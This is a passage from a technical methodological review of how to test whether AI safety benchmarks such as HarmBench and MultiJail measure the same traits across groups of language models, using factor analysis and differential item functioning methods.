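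The truthfulness factor also rests on two benchmarks, and its name doesn't fit one of them, Do-Not-Answer, which consists of harmful requests. Some benchmarks also reflect more than one factor. Abilities on AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, but if AHB loaded only on strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, the formula above would limit their correlation to about 0.01. A confirmatory model that assigned each benchmark to only one factor would therefore fit badly in any group, and an analyst could mistake the poor fit for a failure of configural invariance.

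### More than one factor inside HarmBench

A single benchmark can also contain several factors. HarmBench has three categories of items: 199 standard items that make a direct harmful request, 99 contextual items that add a longer scenario, and 100 copyright items that ask for protected text. Stewart and colleagues compared statistical models that assume one ability with models that assume a separate but correlated ability for each category. They hid 20% of the responses, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this with five splits.

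| Statistical model | Abilities | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| One-parameter (equal discriminations) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, exploratory | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, by category | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, by harm domain | 7 | 0.255 |

The best one-dimensional model gave the actual responses a geometric mean probability of 0.72 (e^−0.322). The three-category model gave them 0.77 and did better in all five splits. Stewart and colleagues prefer it to the seven-domain version because it predicts almost as well with fewer parameters.

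The figure of 0.470 overstates the case against a single dimension. The one-parameter model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the training responses at least as well. Yet its AIC was 25,806, against 17,158 for the one-parameter model, a gap far larger than the penalty for extra parameters explains. The fitting procedure probably failed. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the human testing conditions for which the standard estimation methods were built. The fairer comparisons still favour three abilities. Log-loss falls from 0.330 with one ability to 0.263 with three if all items discriminate equally, and from 0.322 to 0.261 in three-parameter models.

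Copyright accounts for much of the separation. Standard and contextual abilities correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates at only 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a request as harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one in every split, but by a smaller margin (0.278 against 0.293).

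An independent audit supports treating copyright as a special case. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, fitted a multidimensional item response model to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labels showing which benchmarks were meant to test safety. It found two main dimensions, which it identified as safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's standard and contextual items aligned with safety, while its copyright items leaned towards reasoning.

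The same audit found larger mismatches elsewhere. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that benchmark suites often classify as a safety test, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and not significantly with safety. If one group of models reasons better than another, it will score higher on such items even when the two are equally safe. This kind of audit can therefore identify items to remove or model separately before testing invariance. Its results depend on which benchmarks and models are included, as Ai2 acknowledges. Another mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

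### One main factor in multilingual jailbreaks

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports a much simpler structure for MultiJail, with one dominant factor. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the study's threshold of 3. Once the researchers accounted for that factor, the remaining correlations averaged 0.027 between items in the same harm category and 0.004 between items in different ones, both well below the usual warning level of 0.2. Models that refuse to help with theft, for example, also tend to refuse to help with terrorism or fraud.

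On XSafety the ratio was only 3.31, which the study calls borderline. XSafety covers a wider range of behaviour, including goal hijacking, in which a prompt is meant to divert the model from its assigned task. Resisting such prompts may depend on something other than a readiness to refuse.

### Why the answers differ

| Study | Behaviours covered | What it analysed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
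| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Refusal, over-refusal, truthfulness | Eight benchmark abilities, then single items | Open-weight and closed | Two or three factors |
| Stewart and colleagues | Refusal, including copyright | Single items of one benchmark | Open-weight and closed | More than one factor |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | Refusal in ten languages | Single items of two benchmarks | Closed only | One main factor; borderline on XSafety |

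Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the range of behaviours tested. An analysis cannot find a truthfulness factor in a benchmark with no questions about truthfulness, and MultiJail's 18 harm categories include neither copyright nor over-refusal. Broader suites tend to reveal more dimensions. *aiXamine* (2026), which covers 46 tests of safety, security and privacy and more than 120 models, reports that privacy is almost unrelated to the other dimensions.

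Combining a benchmark's items into a single score hides any structure among them. The two-stage analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gives each language model one HarmBench ability, so it cannot separate standard from contextual requests. Their version of HarmBench had only 296 items, which suggests that they left out all the copyright requests.

The criteria differ too, and this matters more than the table suggests. Suppose that a benchmark has two factors with correlation φ, each measured by the same large number of equally good items. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is then approximately

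(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

At φ = 0.785, the correlation between standard and contextual requests in HarmBench, the ratio is 8.3. A researcher who applied the threshold of 3, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5, would call such items one-dimensional, even though a comparison of held-out predictions would show two dimensions. MultiJail's ratio of 7.37 is likewise compatible with two distinct factors that correlate at 0.76. An analyst who only wants to rank models may reasonably treat these as one trait, but a test of invariance is more demanding because two groups with the same average across both factors may still differ on each.

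Whether two benchmarks appear to measure one trait or two can depend on the direction of scoring. Desai and colleagues tested whether one shared trait or two separate traits better predicted responses to pairs of benchmarks. Separate traits helped most for refusal paired with over-refusal. But in their model a higher trait value always raises the chance of passing, so a shared trait cannot represent scores that move in opposite directions unless the analyst reverses one of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed negative loadings and placed the two behaviours at opposite ends of one factor. Analysts should therefore decide the direction of scoring before they test how many factors there are.

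### A factor made of group averages

The choice of models can matter even more than the choice of items. In an invented example, two equally large groups of models, closed and open-weight, are scored on two benchmarks. Within each group, the benchmarks are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.10. The closed models average 0.27 higher on both benchmarks, the size of the gap Stewart and colleagues found on HarmBench.

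Each group's mean then lies 0.135 from the overall mean. Squaring this gives 0.018, which is the covariance that the group difference adds when an analyst pools the data. The variance of each benchmark is this 0.018 plus the 0.010 within groups. The pooled correlation is therefore

r = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.010) ≈ 0.65

Once a model's group is known, its score on one benchmark does not help predict its score on the other, even though the correlation across the pooled groups looks like evidence of a shared trait.

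Adding benchmarks strengthens the illusion. If eight benchmarks behave this way, every pair correlates at about 0.65. The first eigenvalue is 5.5, or 69% of the variance, nearly 16 times the second. One factor with loadings of 0.80 reproduces every correlation exactly, so both fit indices are perfect. Predictions of held-out scores also improve, because the factor identifies the group. None of the methods above would reveal that this "safety factor" only records whether a model is closed or open-weight.

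Pooling can also hide or reverse a real relationship. If the closed models scored 0.27 higher on one benchmark and 0.27 lower on the other, the pooled correlation would be −0.65. It would be −0.47 even if the benchmarks correlated at +0.50 within each group.

Such reversals occur in real data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examined whether the similarity of a model's internal representations of two African languages predicts how well a skill learned in one carries over to the other. The correlation was −0.18 across three pooled models, but +0.37, +0.51 and +0.60 within the individual models. Pooling languages can also change a correlation. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), also on African languages, one correlation fell from 0.296 to 0.061 when the analysis controlled for language, and another changed from −0.009 to −0.127.

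An analyst therefore has to fit the structure within each group before comparing groups. None of the three safety studies did so. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and Stewart and colleagues, fitted their factors to closed and open-weight models together. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports no separate factor analysis for any model family or language. In that study, the eight non-reasoning configurations of Grok had an average ability of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole pool. A gap of that size could account for part of the dominant first dimension.

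Desai and colleagues come closest to checking within groups. They repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and their main findings held in both. This makes it less likely that differences between generations of models produced the correlations, but differences between developers or between open-weight and closed models could still have produced them.

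When groups are too small to analyse separately, the analyst can subtract each group's mean from its members' scores and factor-analyse what remains. In the invented example, this gives the correct correlation of zero. Small groups can then contribute to a shared estimate, although a developer with only one model contributes nothing. The method assumes that the correlations are the same in every group. The analyst can use it to choose a structure that does not depend on group averages, but still needs separate data from each group to test whether the structure holds there.

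## Testing the factors, loadings and intercepts step by step

Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis is the standard way to test a chosen structure for invariance. The analyst fits the structure to both groups several times, each time forcing one more set of parameters to be equal across the groups, and checks how much worse the fit becomes. If equal loadings fit almost as well as separate ones, the data give no reason to think that the loadings differ. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to Jöreskog's work in 1971.

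### The sequence of models

Each model in the sequence predicts the means, variances and covariances of the benchmark scores in every group. For group g, the predictions are

μ_g = ν_g + Λ_g α_g

Σ_g = Λ_g Ψ_g Λ_g′ + Θ_g

In the first equation, μ_g contains the benchmark means, ν_g the intercepts, Λ_g the loadings and α_g the factor means. In the second, Σ_g contains the variances and covariances of the benchmarks, Ψ_g (psi) those of the factors, and Θ_g (capital theta) the residual variances. The prime turns the rows of Λ_g into columns. If two benchmarks load on the same factor, their predicted covariance is the product of their loadings and the factor's variance.

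The analyst then works through five steps:

1. Fit the structure to each group separately.
2. Fit it to both groups jointly, with no equalities (the configural model).
3. Make the loadings equal across groups (metric).
4. Make the intercepts equal as well (scalar).
5. Make the residual variances equal as well (strict).

The first two steps test whether the factor structure describes both groups. With language models, it may well not. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models, reports confirmatory factor analyses for eleven sets of questions. CFI ranged from 0.27 to 0.84, far below the usual minimum of 0.95. Comparing loadings between groups would mean little there, because the loadings come from a structure that does not fit the data.

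Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip the last step because comparisons of factor means do not depend on it. For comparing individual respondents, Sočan instead proposes following the scalar model with a test of whether the groups' scores are equally reliable, and then a test of whether their factor means are equal.

### Fixing the scale

The analyst usually sets the scale by giving each factor a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The configural model needs this in both groups, because doubling a factor's standard deviation and halving its loadings would leave every prediction unchanged. Once the analyst constrains the loadings to be equal, the first group sets the unit for both groups, and the second group's factor variances can be freed. Once the intercepts are also constrained to be equal, the first group sets the zero point too, and the second group's factor means can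 be freed. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) follows this order to compare 4,649 boys with 4,842 girls on six questionnaire items about identity and self-efficacy.

Forgetting to free these parameters can produce a false finding of non-invariance. Suppose closed models are safer on average, but the analyst leaves both groups' factor means fixed at 0. The scalar model then cannot represent the difference in safety, so it fits badly even if the benchmarks are invariant.

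Standardising the scores within each group causes the opposite error. Every benchmark mean becomes 0 in both groups, so equal intercepts always fit. Analysts should use raw scores, or standardise them across the whole pool. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues factor-analysed ability estimates, which also need care. They estimated each benchmark's item parameters from all the language models together, which assumes that the items behave alike in every group. Plain pass rates don't require that assumption.

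### Counting the degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom are again the number of observed quantities minus the number of free parameters, but the observed quantities now include means and variances. Our example has two groups, eight benchmarks and the three factors from the previous section. Four benchmarks measure refusal strictness, two measure truthfulness and two measure contextual harm. Each group has 8 means, 8 variances and 28 covariances, for a total of 44 observed quantities per group and 88 overall.

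In the configural model, each group has 8 intercepts, 8 loadings, 8 residual variances and 3 correlations between factors, for a total of 27 free parameters.

| Model | Change from the model before | Free parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | – | 2 × 27 = 54 | 88 − 54 = 34 |
| Metric | 8 loadings made equal, 3 factor variances freed | 54 − 8 + 3 = 49 | 39 |
| Scalar | 8 intercepts made equal, 3 factor means freed | 49 − 8 + 3 = 44 | 44 |
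| Strict | 8 residual variances made equal | 44 − 8 = 36 | 52 |

The same arithmetic reproduces the published 16, 20 and 24 degrees of freedom for the comparison of boys and girls, which used six questionnaire items and two factors. It is also a quick way to check software output. An analyst who forgot to free the factor variances would see 42 degrees of freedom for the metric model instead of 39.

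Metric and scalar invariance each add only five degrees of freedom, spread unevenly across the factors. The four strictness benchmarks give four gaps between the groups' mean scores, and a single difference in factor means has to account for all of them, which leaves three checks. Each factor with two benchmarks leaves only one check. If the gaps on the two truthfulness benchmarks do not match, the analyst can tell that something is wrong but not which benchmark is responsible.

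Real data would probably need a more complex structure, because AHB and TruthfulQA correlate too strongly for each to load only on its own factor. Letting one benchmark load on a second factor uses one degree of freedom per group, so the configural model would have 32 degrees of freedom.

### The trouble with two-benchmark factors

The truthfulness factor has a further problem that the count does not show. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, abilities on its two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, correlate at 0.52, but this correlation alone does not determine the loadings. Loadings of 0.72 and 0.72 would produce it, and so would 0.60 and 0.87.

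To choose between these, the software needs correlations with another factor's benchmarks. If strictness and truthfulness correlate at φ, a strictness benchmark with a loading of 0.9 should correlate with the two truthfulness benchmarks at 0.9 × φ × 0.60 and 0.9 × φ × 0.87. The ratio of these correlations gives the ratio of the two truthfulness loadings. But the estimate of φ is 0.01, so both correlations would be below 0.01. In a group of 40 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so the ratio is just noise.

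The contextual harm factor could supply the missing information if it correlates clearly with truthfulness in both groups. Otherwise the software may fail to converge, report a negative variance, or return arbitrary loadings whose differences between the groups could be mistaken for a failure of metric invariance. The best remedy is to add a third truthfulness benchmark, because the correlations among three benchmarks determine their three loadings without relying on other factors. An analyst without a third benchmark can set the two loadings equal within each group, but this assumes something the test was supposed to examine.

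### How much worse may the fit become?

The chi-square difference test, the oldest way to compare each model with the one before, subtracts the less restricted model's χ² from the more restricted model's. If the added equalities are true, the result follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the difference between the two models'. At the 5% level, the threshold is 11.07 for the metric and scalar steps in the example above, and 15.51 for the strict step.

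In large samples this test rejects almost any equality constraint, even when the groups differ trivially, because χ² grows in proportion to sample size. In a comparison of boys and girls with 9,491 respondents, constraining the loadings to be equal raised χ² by 13.5, and constraining the intercepts raised it by 146.0. Both increases exceed the threshold of 9.49 for four degrees of freedom, but CFI fell by only 0.0003 and 0.0042.

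Researchers therefore look at the change in fit indices instead. Leitgöb and colleagues give a fall in CFI of about 0.01 as the usual limit and attribute it to Cheung and Rensvold (2002) and Chen (2007). Many studies also limit the rise in RMSEA to 0.015. One is *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), which tested a scale of problematic AI use across genders and nationalities.

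The limits vary more than their routine use suggests. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) cites Chen and a later simulation study by Rutkowski and Svetina for limits that let CFI fall by 0.02 and RMSEA rise by 0.03 at the metric step, and by 0.01 and 0.015 after that. Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen (2026), in *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions*, allow CFI to fall by only 0.004. Their limits come from simulations with 10 or 20 groups of 600 to 6,000 people. The CFI fall of 0.0042 between boys and girls would be within the limits of 0.02 and 0.01 but slightly over 0.004.

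### Why these limits mislead with 30 to 80 models

A limit on the change in CFI is only useful if chance alone rarely exceeds it. As long as neither model fits so well that CFI reaches its ceiling of 1,

fall in CFI = (Δχ² − Δdf) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where Δ marks the difference between the two models and the subscript 0 marks the baseline, as before. In the comparison of boys and girls, the denominator was about 34,000. For CFI to fall by 0.01, χ² would have had to rise by about 340 more than its expected value, whereas chance moves it by about 3.

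For a pool of 81 models, the number that Stewart and colleagues analysed, the denominator would be far smaller, roughly 300 if eight benchmarks correlated about as strongly as those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. The limit of 0.01 would then be reached when χ² rose by only 3 more than expected. With five degrees of freedom, a larger rise occurs by chance about 16% of the time even if the benchmarks are perfectly invariant.

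RMSEA can be worse. Suppose the configural model's χ² exactly equals its 34 degrees of freedom, so that its RMSEA is zero. Adding equal loadings that are true would still push RMSEA above 0.015 about 37% of the time. (This uses the common multi-group version, which multiplies RMSEA by the square root of the number of groups.)

Tests on small pools of models also miss real differences, so a non-significant result from one is weak evidence of invariance. If the intercepts differed between two groups of AI models by as much as they did between boys and girls, a chi-square test with 81 models would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. That difference was small, but even large ones can be missed. Among the 48 closed and 33 open-weight models of Stewart and colleagues, if a benchmark had a loading of 0.80 in the closed group, its loading in the open-weight group would have to be below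 about 0.56 for the difference to be significant.

These calculations are optimistic because they treat the models as independent and rely on approximations that hold in large samples, even though the configural model estimates 27 parameters from only the 33 open-weight models.

A better approach is to derive cutoffs for the pool at hand. To test equal loadings, the analyst fits the metric model and uses it to simulate several hundred datasets with the real group sizes, factor means and factor variances. Fitting the configural and metric models to each simulated dataset shows how far CFI falls when the loadings are equal. The cutoff is the drop that only 5% of the datasets exceed. Repeating the simulation with a loading difference large enough to matter shows how often the test would detect it. If the test would detect it only 20% of the time, the analyst should report that the data cannot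 show whether the loadings are equal. *On the Investigation of Measurement Invariance* (Sterner, 2025) lists such tailored cutoffs among the topics for future research.

### Comparing loadings with a congruence coefficient

When a pool is too small for the full sequence, an analyst can run an exploratory factor analysis in each group and compare the loadings directly. Tucker's congruence coefficient does this for one factor at a time:

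c = Σ xⱼyⱼ / √(Σ xⱼ² · Σ yⱼ²)

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the loadings of benchmark j in the two groups. The coefficient is 1 if the loadings are proportional, and researchers conventionally treat two factors as the same if it is at least 0.95.

That convention is too generous for a test of invariance. Suppose four benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one group and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the other. The order is reversed, but c is 2.20/2.30, or 0.96. Any two sets of fairly high positive loadings will give a similar result. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots for advice, points out that nobody has calibrated the conventional bands against a distribution. It also warns about the rotation that analysts use to line up the two solutions before comparing them. With six factors, this rotation has 15 free parameters, which could absorb real differences.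 *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, also concludes that the raw coefficient overstates how well factor structure is preserved.

A permutation test supplies the missing distribution. The analyst should again subtract each group's mean from its members' scores, then shuffle the group labels, keeping related models together. The shuffled coefficients show how much congruence to expect from two groups of these sizes with the same loadings. If the real coefficient is lower than nearly all of them, the loadings differ. Shuffling the benchmark labels, or each column of scores separately, shows how much congruence unrelated factors would have, and almost any two groups of models will exceed that.

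*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows that a factor structure can depend heavily on one developer's models. In the study, 25 models from 17 developers answered a 240-item questionnaire about their own behaviour, and the researchers found five factors in the answers. Across random halves of the data, congruence was at least 0.957 for every factor. The lowest congruence fell to 0.839 without Google's models, to 0.806 without Anthropic's, and to 0.611, for a factor the study calls verbosity, without OpenAI's four models. Random halves contain models from every large developer, so agreement between them could not have revealed this dependence.

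Congruence ignores intercepts altogether. However high it is, it cannot justify comparing the average safety of two groups.

### Exploratory and single-model alternatives

Exploratory multi-group analysis suits cases where the factor structure is uncertain. It lets every benchmark load on every factor in both groups, then tests whether all the loadings are equal across groups. Sterner argues that fixing loadings at zero, as a confirmatory model does, can be too strict and distort the test, and that an exploratory analysis can also check secondary loadings for invariance. He recommends a rotation that favors a simple pattern of loadings within each group and similar patterns across groups. The exploratory model has more parameters, so with three factors and eight benchmarks, the configural model has 14 degrees of freedom instead of 34.

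His exploratory factor analysis trees search for the groups by splitting the data wherever the loadings change with a background variable such as age. For AI models, that variable could be size or release date, so the analyst wouldn't have to choose a dividing line in advance. But each split leaves fewer models on either side, and pools of 80 are too small for many splits.

Small pools may be better served by a model with multiple indicators and multiple causes, known as MIMIC. It fits one structure to all respondents and adds group membership as a predictor:

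x = ν + λξ + βG + ε

ξ = γG + ζ

G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The coefficient γ (gamma) is the difference between the groups in the factor, β (beta) is any further difference on that benchmark, and ζ (zeta) is the variation in the factor within groups. A nonzero β means unequal intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues note that MIMIC needs smaller samples than multi-group analysis. In the example with eight benchmarks, it has 30 parameters before the analyst adds any β, compared with 54 in the configural model. It has fewer because it assumes that the loadings are equal, which the basic version cannot test. At least one benchmark per factor must also have a β of zero, or the software could not separate β from γ.

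### Allowing small differences, or a few large ones

Exact equality is a strict requirement, especially with many groups. Bayesian approximate invariance replaces it with a prior under which differences between groups are probably small. With a typical prior variance of 0.01, the analyst assumes that 95% of the differences between two groups' loadings lie within 0.2 of zero. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend trying several variances and keeping the smallest that still fits well. They find the method works best when there are many groups and many small differences that cancel out.

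With few models per group, the result depends largely on the prior. Suppose a benchmark's loading is about 0.8 and the estimates from 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models differ by 0.30. The prior would shrink that difference to about 0.11, but with groups as large as the boys and girls, the difference would stay at 0.30. An analyst could therefore find "approximate invariance" between two developers mainly because the prior assumed it.

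Alignment optimization assumes instead that most parameters are equal and a few may differ a lot. It starts from the configural model and keeps its fit, then searches for the factor means and variances that leave as few differences in loadings and intercepts as possible.

Suppose four benchmarks have loadings of 1 in both groups, and group A scores higher than group B by 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. If A's factor mean is 0.3 higher, three benchmarks are invariant and the fourth has an intercept difference of 0.4. If A's factor mean is 0.4 higher, the average of the gaps, three intercepts differ by 0.1 and the fourth by 0.3. Alignment produces the first solution because its penalty grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so one large difference adds less to the total penalty than several small ones.

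This is reasonable if most benchmarks are unbiased. As a rule of thumb, Leitgöb and colleagues expect alignment to work when fewer than 20% of the parameters differ and the differences are spread across groups. But if three of the four benchmarks shared the same bias, the algorithm would treat the unbiased one as the outlier. That could happen with refusal strictness, because language models score the responses on all four of its benchmarks and might share a bias toward one developer's style.

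The alignment method is most useful for comparing many developers at once, if each has enough models. Like other ordinary multi-group methods, it is not suitable for comparing languages.

### Factor analysis and item response theory can disagree

An analyst could also test invariance with item response theory instead of factor analysis. Baghaei and colleagues applied both approaches to the same data, 33 questionnaire scales from a 2023 international study of computer literacy. The respondents were 132,889 students and 60,835 teachers in 32 education systems.

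In factor analysis, only 14 of the 33 scales passed the configural step, six of those passed the metric step, and one passed the scalar step. Under item response theory, 32 scales counted as invariant when all items had the same discrimination, and 31 when discriminations could vary.

Factor analysis tests whether the whole structure holds in all 32 systems at once, so many small misfits add up. For item response theory, the researchers instead used the root mean square deviation (RMSD) to measure how far each item's curve in each country lay from a common curve. The RMSD shows whether one curve describes an item well enough everywhere, but it does not test whether the number of factors is the same.

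The cutoffs also explain much of the disagreement. Baghaei and colleagues flagged an item only if its RMSD exceeded 0.25, though they mention that the researchers who introduced the statistic for this purpose recommended 0.10. In the study's results, each of the 33 scales has at least one item above 0.10 in at least one country. Since a single flagged item disqualifies a scale, all 33 would have failed the item response theory test at the lower cutoff.

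The finding that no HarmBench item functioned differently for closed and open-weight models therefore does not imply that a factor analysis of safety benchmarks would support scalar invariance. Anyone who reports an invariance test should state the method, the cutoff and the size of the differences, since "invariant" alone could mean very different things.

### No full test of a safety suite yet

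Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published study that runs this sequence on a suite of safety benchmarks to compare open-weight with closed models or base with chat models. The closest work on safety covers only parts of the sequence. Stewart and colleagues compared closed with open-weight models, but on the individual items of one benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues established a structure for eight benchmarks but did not test it across groups.

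Other studies have tested invariance for different groups or traits. Sühr and colleagues showed that a personality test lacks invariance between humans and language models. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested all four levels of invariance, but its respondents were men and women simulated by a language model. CFI was 0.954 for the configural model and 0.953 with equal loadings, then dropped to 0.932 with equal intercepts. The study reports limited evidence for scalar invariance.

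Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their responses and scores, and this dataset is the obvious place to begin. It covers closed and open-weight models, although an analyst would first have to deal with related models and the weak truthfulness factor. The dataset has only chat models, so comparing them with base models would require new data.

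## Screening single items for group differences

A multi-group factor analysis estimates dozens of parameters at once, which is too many for groups of 11 or 21 models. Screening for differential item functioning (DIF) instead checks, one item at a time, whether equally able models from the two groups pass at the same rate. Safety benchmarks suit this approach because their hundreds of items together give a fairly precise estimate of each model's ability. Comparing the groups on any one item then requires estimating only one more parameter.

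A screen has five steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability from its responses to all the items.
2. Match the models on ability.
3. Compare the groups' pass rates on each item among matched models.
4. Correct for the number of items tested.
5. Judge whether the remaining differences are large enough to matter.

### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts models into ability bands and compares the groups within each band. Stewart and colleagues used three bands for their 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models. The odds of passing are the number of passes per failure, and the method combines the bands into one ratio of group A's odds to group B's:

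OR = Σ(A_pass × B_fail / N) / Σ(A_fail × B_pass / N)

The sums run over the bands, and N is the number of models in a band. A ratio of 1 means that equally able models have the same odds in both groups. Here are invented counts for one item:

| Ability band | A pass | A fail | B pass | B fail | N | A_pass × B_fail / N | A_fail × B_pass / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
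| Middle | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.364 | 0.818 |
| High | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 0.000 | 0.364 |
| Sum | 12 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 32 | 0.564 | 2.182 |

The ratio is 0.564 / 2.182, or about 0.26, so a model from group A has roughly a quarter of the odds of an equally able model from group B. Analysts usually work with the logarithm, here −1.35, because swapping the group labels only changes its sign.

### Why so large a difference may not count

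The usual formula gives this logarithm a standard error of about 0.99. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.04 to 1.8, so the difference would not be significant even if this were the only item tested. The high band contributes little because only one of its 11 models failed.

Testing many items further increases the evidence needed to flag any one of them. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would flag about 20 of 398 items. ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* likewise notes that when a screen of school examination items flags only about 5% of them, many of the flags may be false.

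Stewart and colleagues set their family-wise cutoff by simulation. They generated 5,000 tables of responses from their fitted item response model, which has no group differences, and attached the real group labels. They ran the whole screen on each table and recorded the largest absolute log odds ratio across items. The cutoff is the value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of the tables, which limits the chance of even one false flag to 5%.

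If all 398 log odds ratios had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1, the cutoff would be about 3.8. An item would be flagged only if the odds differed by a factor of 45, so the invented item, with a factor of about 4, would be missed. The real cutoff depends heavily on items that nearly all models pass, because their log odds ratios are the noisiest and the largest value tends to be one of them. Dividing each log odds ratio by its standard error first would stop those items from determining the cutoff for the others.

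The simulated cutoff also accounts for imperfect matching, because the simulated tables contain the same mismatch as the real ones. If group B is more able overall, its models will tend to be more able within each band too. For an item with a discrimination of 2, an average ability gap of 0.3 within the bands shifts the log odds ratio by about 0.6, even without DIF.

A less strict correction is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* does this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

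p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

where k is the rank and m the number of items. The procedure flags that item and all those ranked before it. With 398 items, the 40th smallest p-value could be as high as 0.005. This suits a screen that only selects items for human review, while an accusation against a particular item calls for a family-wise cutoff. The choice can matter a great deal. In the comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic, 94 HarmBench items exceeded their own item-specific cutoffs, but only 13 exceeded the family-wise one.

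### Judging the size of the difference

Educational testers often multiply the log odds ratio by −2.35 and sort the results into three classes. The invented item's result is 3.2. Class C, for the largest differences, requires a value of at least 1.5 and statistical significance. These thresholds may not suit language models. When *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* applied the scheme to MultiJail, almost every prompt fell into class C. The study could not compute a Mantel-Haenszel ratio for about 32% of prompt-language pairs, because some ability bands had too few passes or failures.

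Differences in pass rates are easier to interpret than odds ratios, but they depend on ability. An odds ratio of 0.26 lowers a pass rate of 80% by 29 percentage points, but a pass rate of 98% by only 5. The review *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) therefore describes averaging the difference over a stated range of abilities, with the same weights for both groups. Averaging signed differences lets opposite ones cancel, while averaging absolute differences shows the total amount of DIF.

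A large difference on one item may barely affect the benchmark's score. A gap of 29 points on one item of 398 changes the average by 0.07 points. Thirteen such gaps in the same direction would change it by about 0.9 points.

An item can show DIF and still be fair. The *dif primer* from ETS, an American testing organisation, gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. The question is fair in a licensing test for nurses, who all ought to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. Similarly, if one developer's models are unusually good at refusing requests about chemical weapons, those items still belong in a test of dangerous knowledge even though they show DIF.

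### Logistic regression with a group term

Logistic regression avoids cutting ability into bands. For each item, the analyst fits

logit P(pass) = β₀ + β₁θ̂ + β₂G + β₃θ̂G

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), θ̂ is the model's estimated ability, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Without the last term, β₂ is the log odds ratio between equally able models, so a nonzero value indicates uniform DIF. A nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF, which the Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss if the item favours one group in the low band and the other in the high band.

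When groups are small, the estimate of β₂ can be infinite. If all 11 models in one group pass an item, for example, the fit keeps improving as β₂ grows. Stewart and colleagues fitted the equation without β₃ and added a ridge penalty, which increases with the square of each coefficient and so keeps the estimates finite. *A Machine Learning Approach to Assess Differential Item Functioning in Psychometric Questionnaires* (Ebrahimi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2021) also recommends penalties for small groups, where ordinary maximum likelihood estimates can be substantially biased. Because a penalty shrinks real differences too, the cutoff has to come from simulations that use the same penalty.

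### Comparing item curves with Lord's chi-square

Lord's test compares an item's whole curve between groups. The analyst fits an item response model in each group, which gives each item two discriminations and two difficulties, and then computes

χ² = d′(V_A + V_B)⁻¹d

Here d contains the differences in discrimination and difficulty, and V_A and V_B contain the variances and covariances of each group's estimates. If the item has no DIF, the result follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose 5% threshold is 5.99.

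Suppose an item's discrimination is 1.5 in one group and 1.0 in the other, with a standard error of 0.4 in each. Its difficulty is 0.2 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, with a standard error of 0.25 in each. Ignoring covariances, χ² is 0.5²/0.32 + 0.7²/0.125, or 4.7, so differences of this size would not be significant. With 11 models, the standard errors would probably be larger. Adding V_A and V_B also assumes that the groups contain different models, but language comparisons test the same models in each language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* uses Lord's statistic only to rank its prompts.

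An analyst must put both groups' item difficulties on the same scale before subtracting one set from the other. The responses alone are not enough to establish that scale.

### A harder test or a few harder items

A multi-group item response model can give each group an overall difficulty and each item its own shift:

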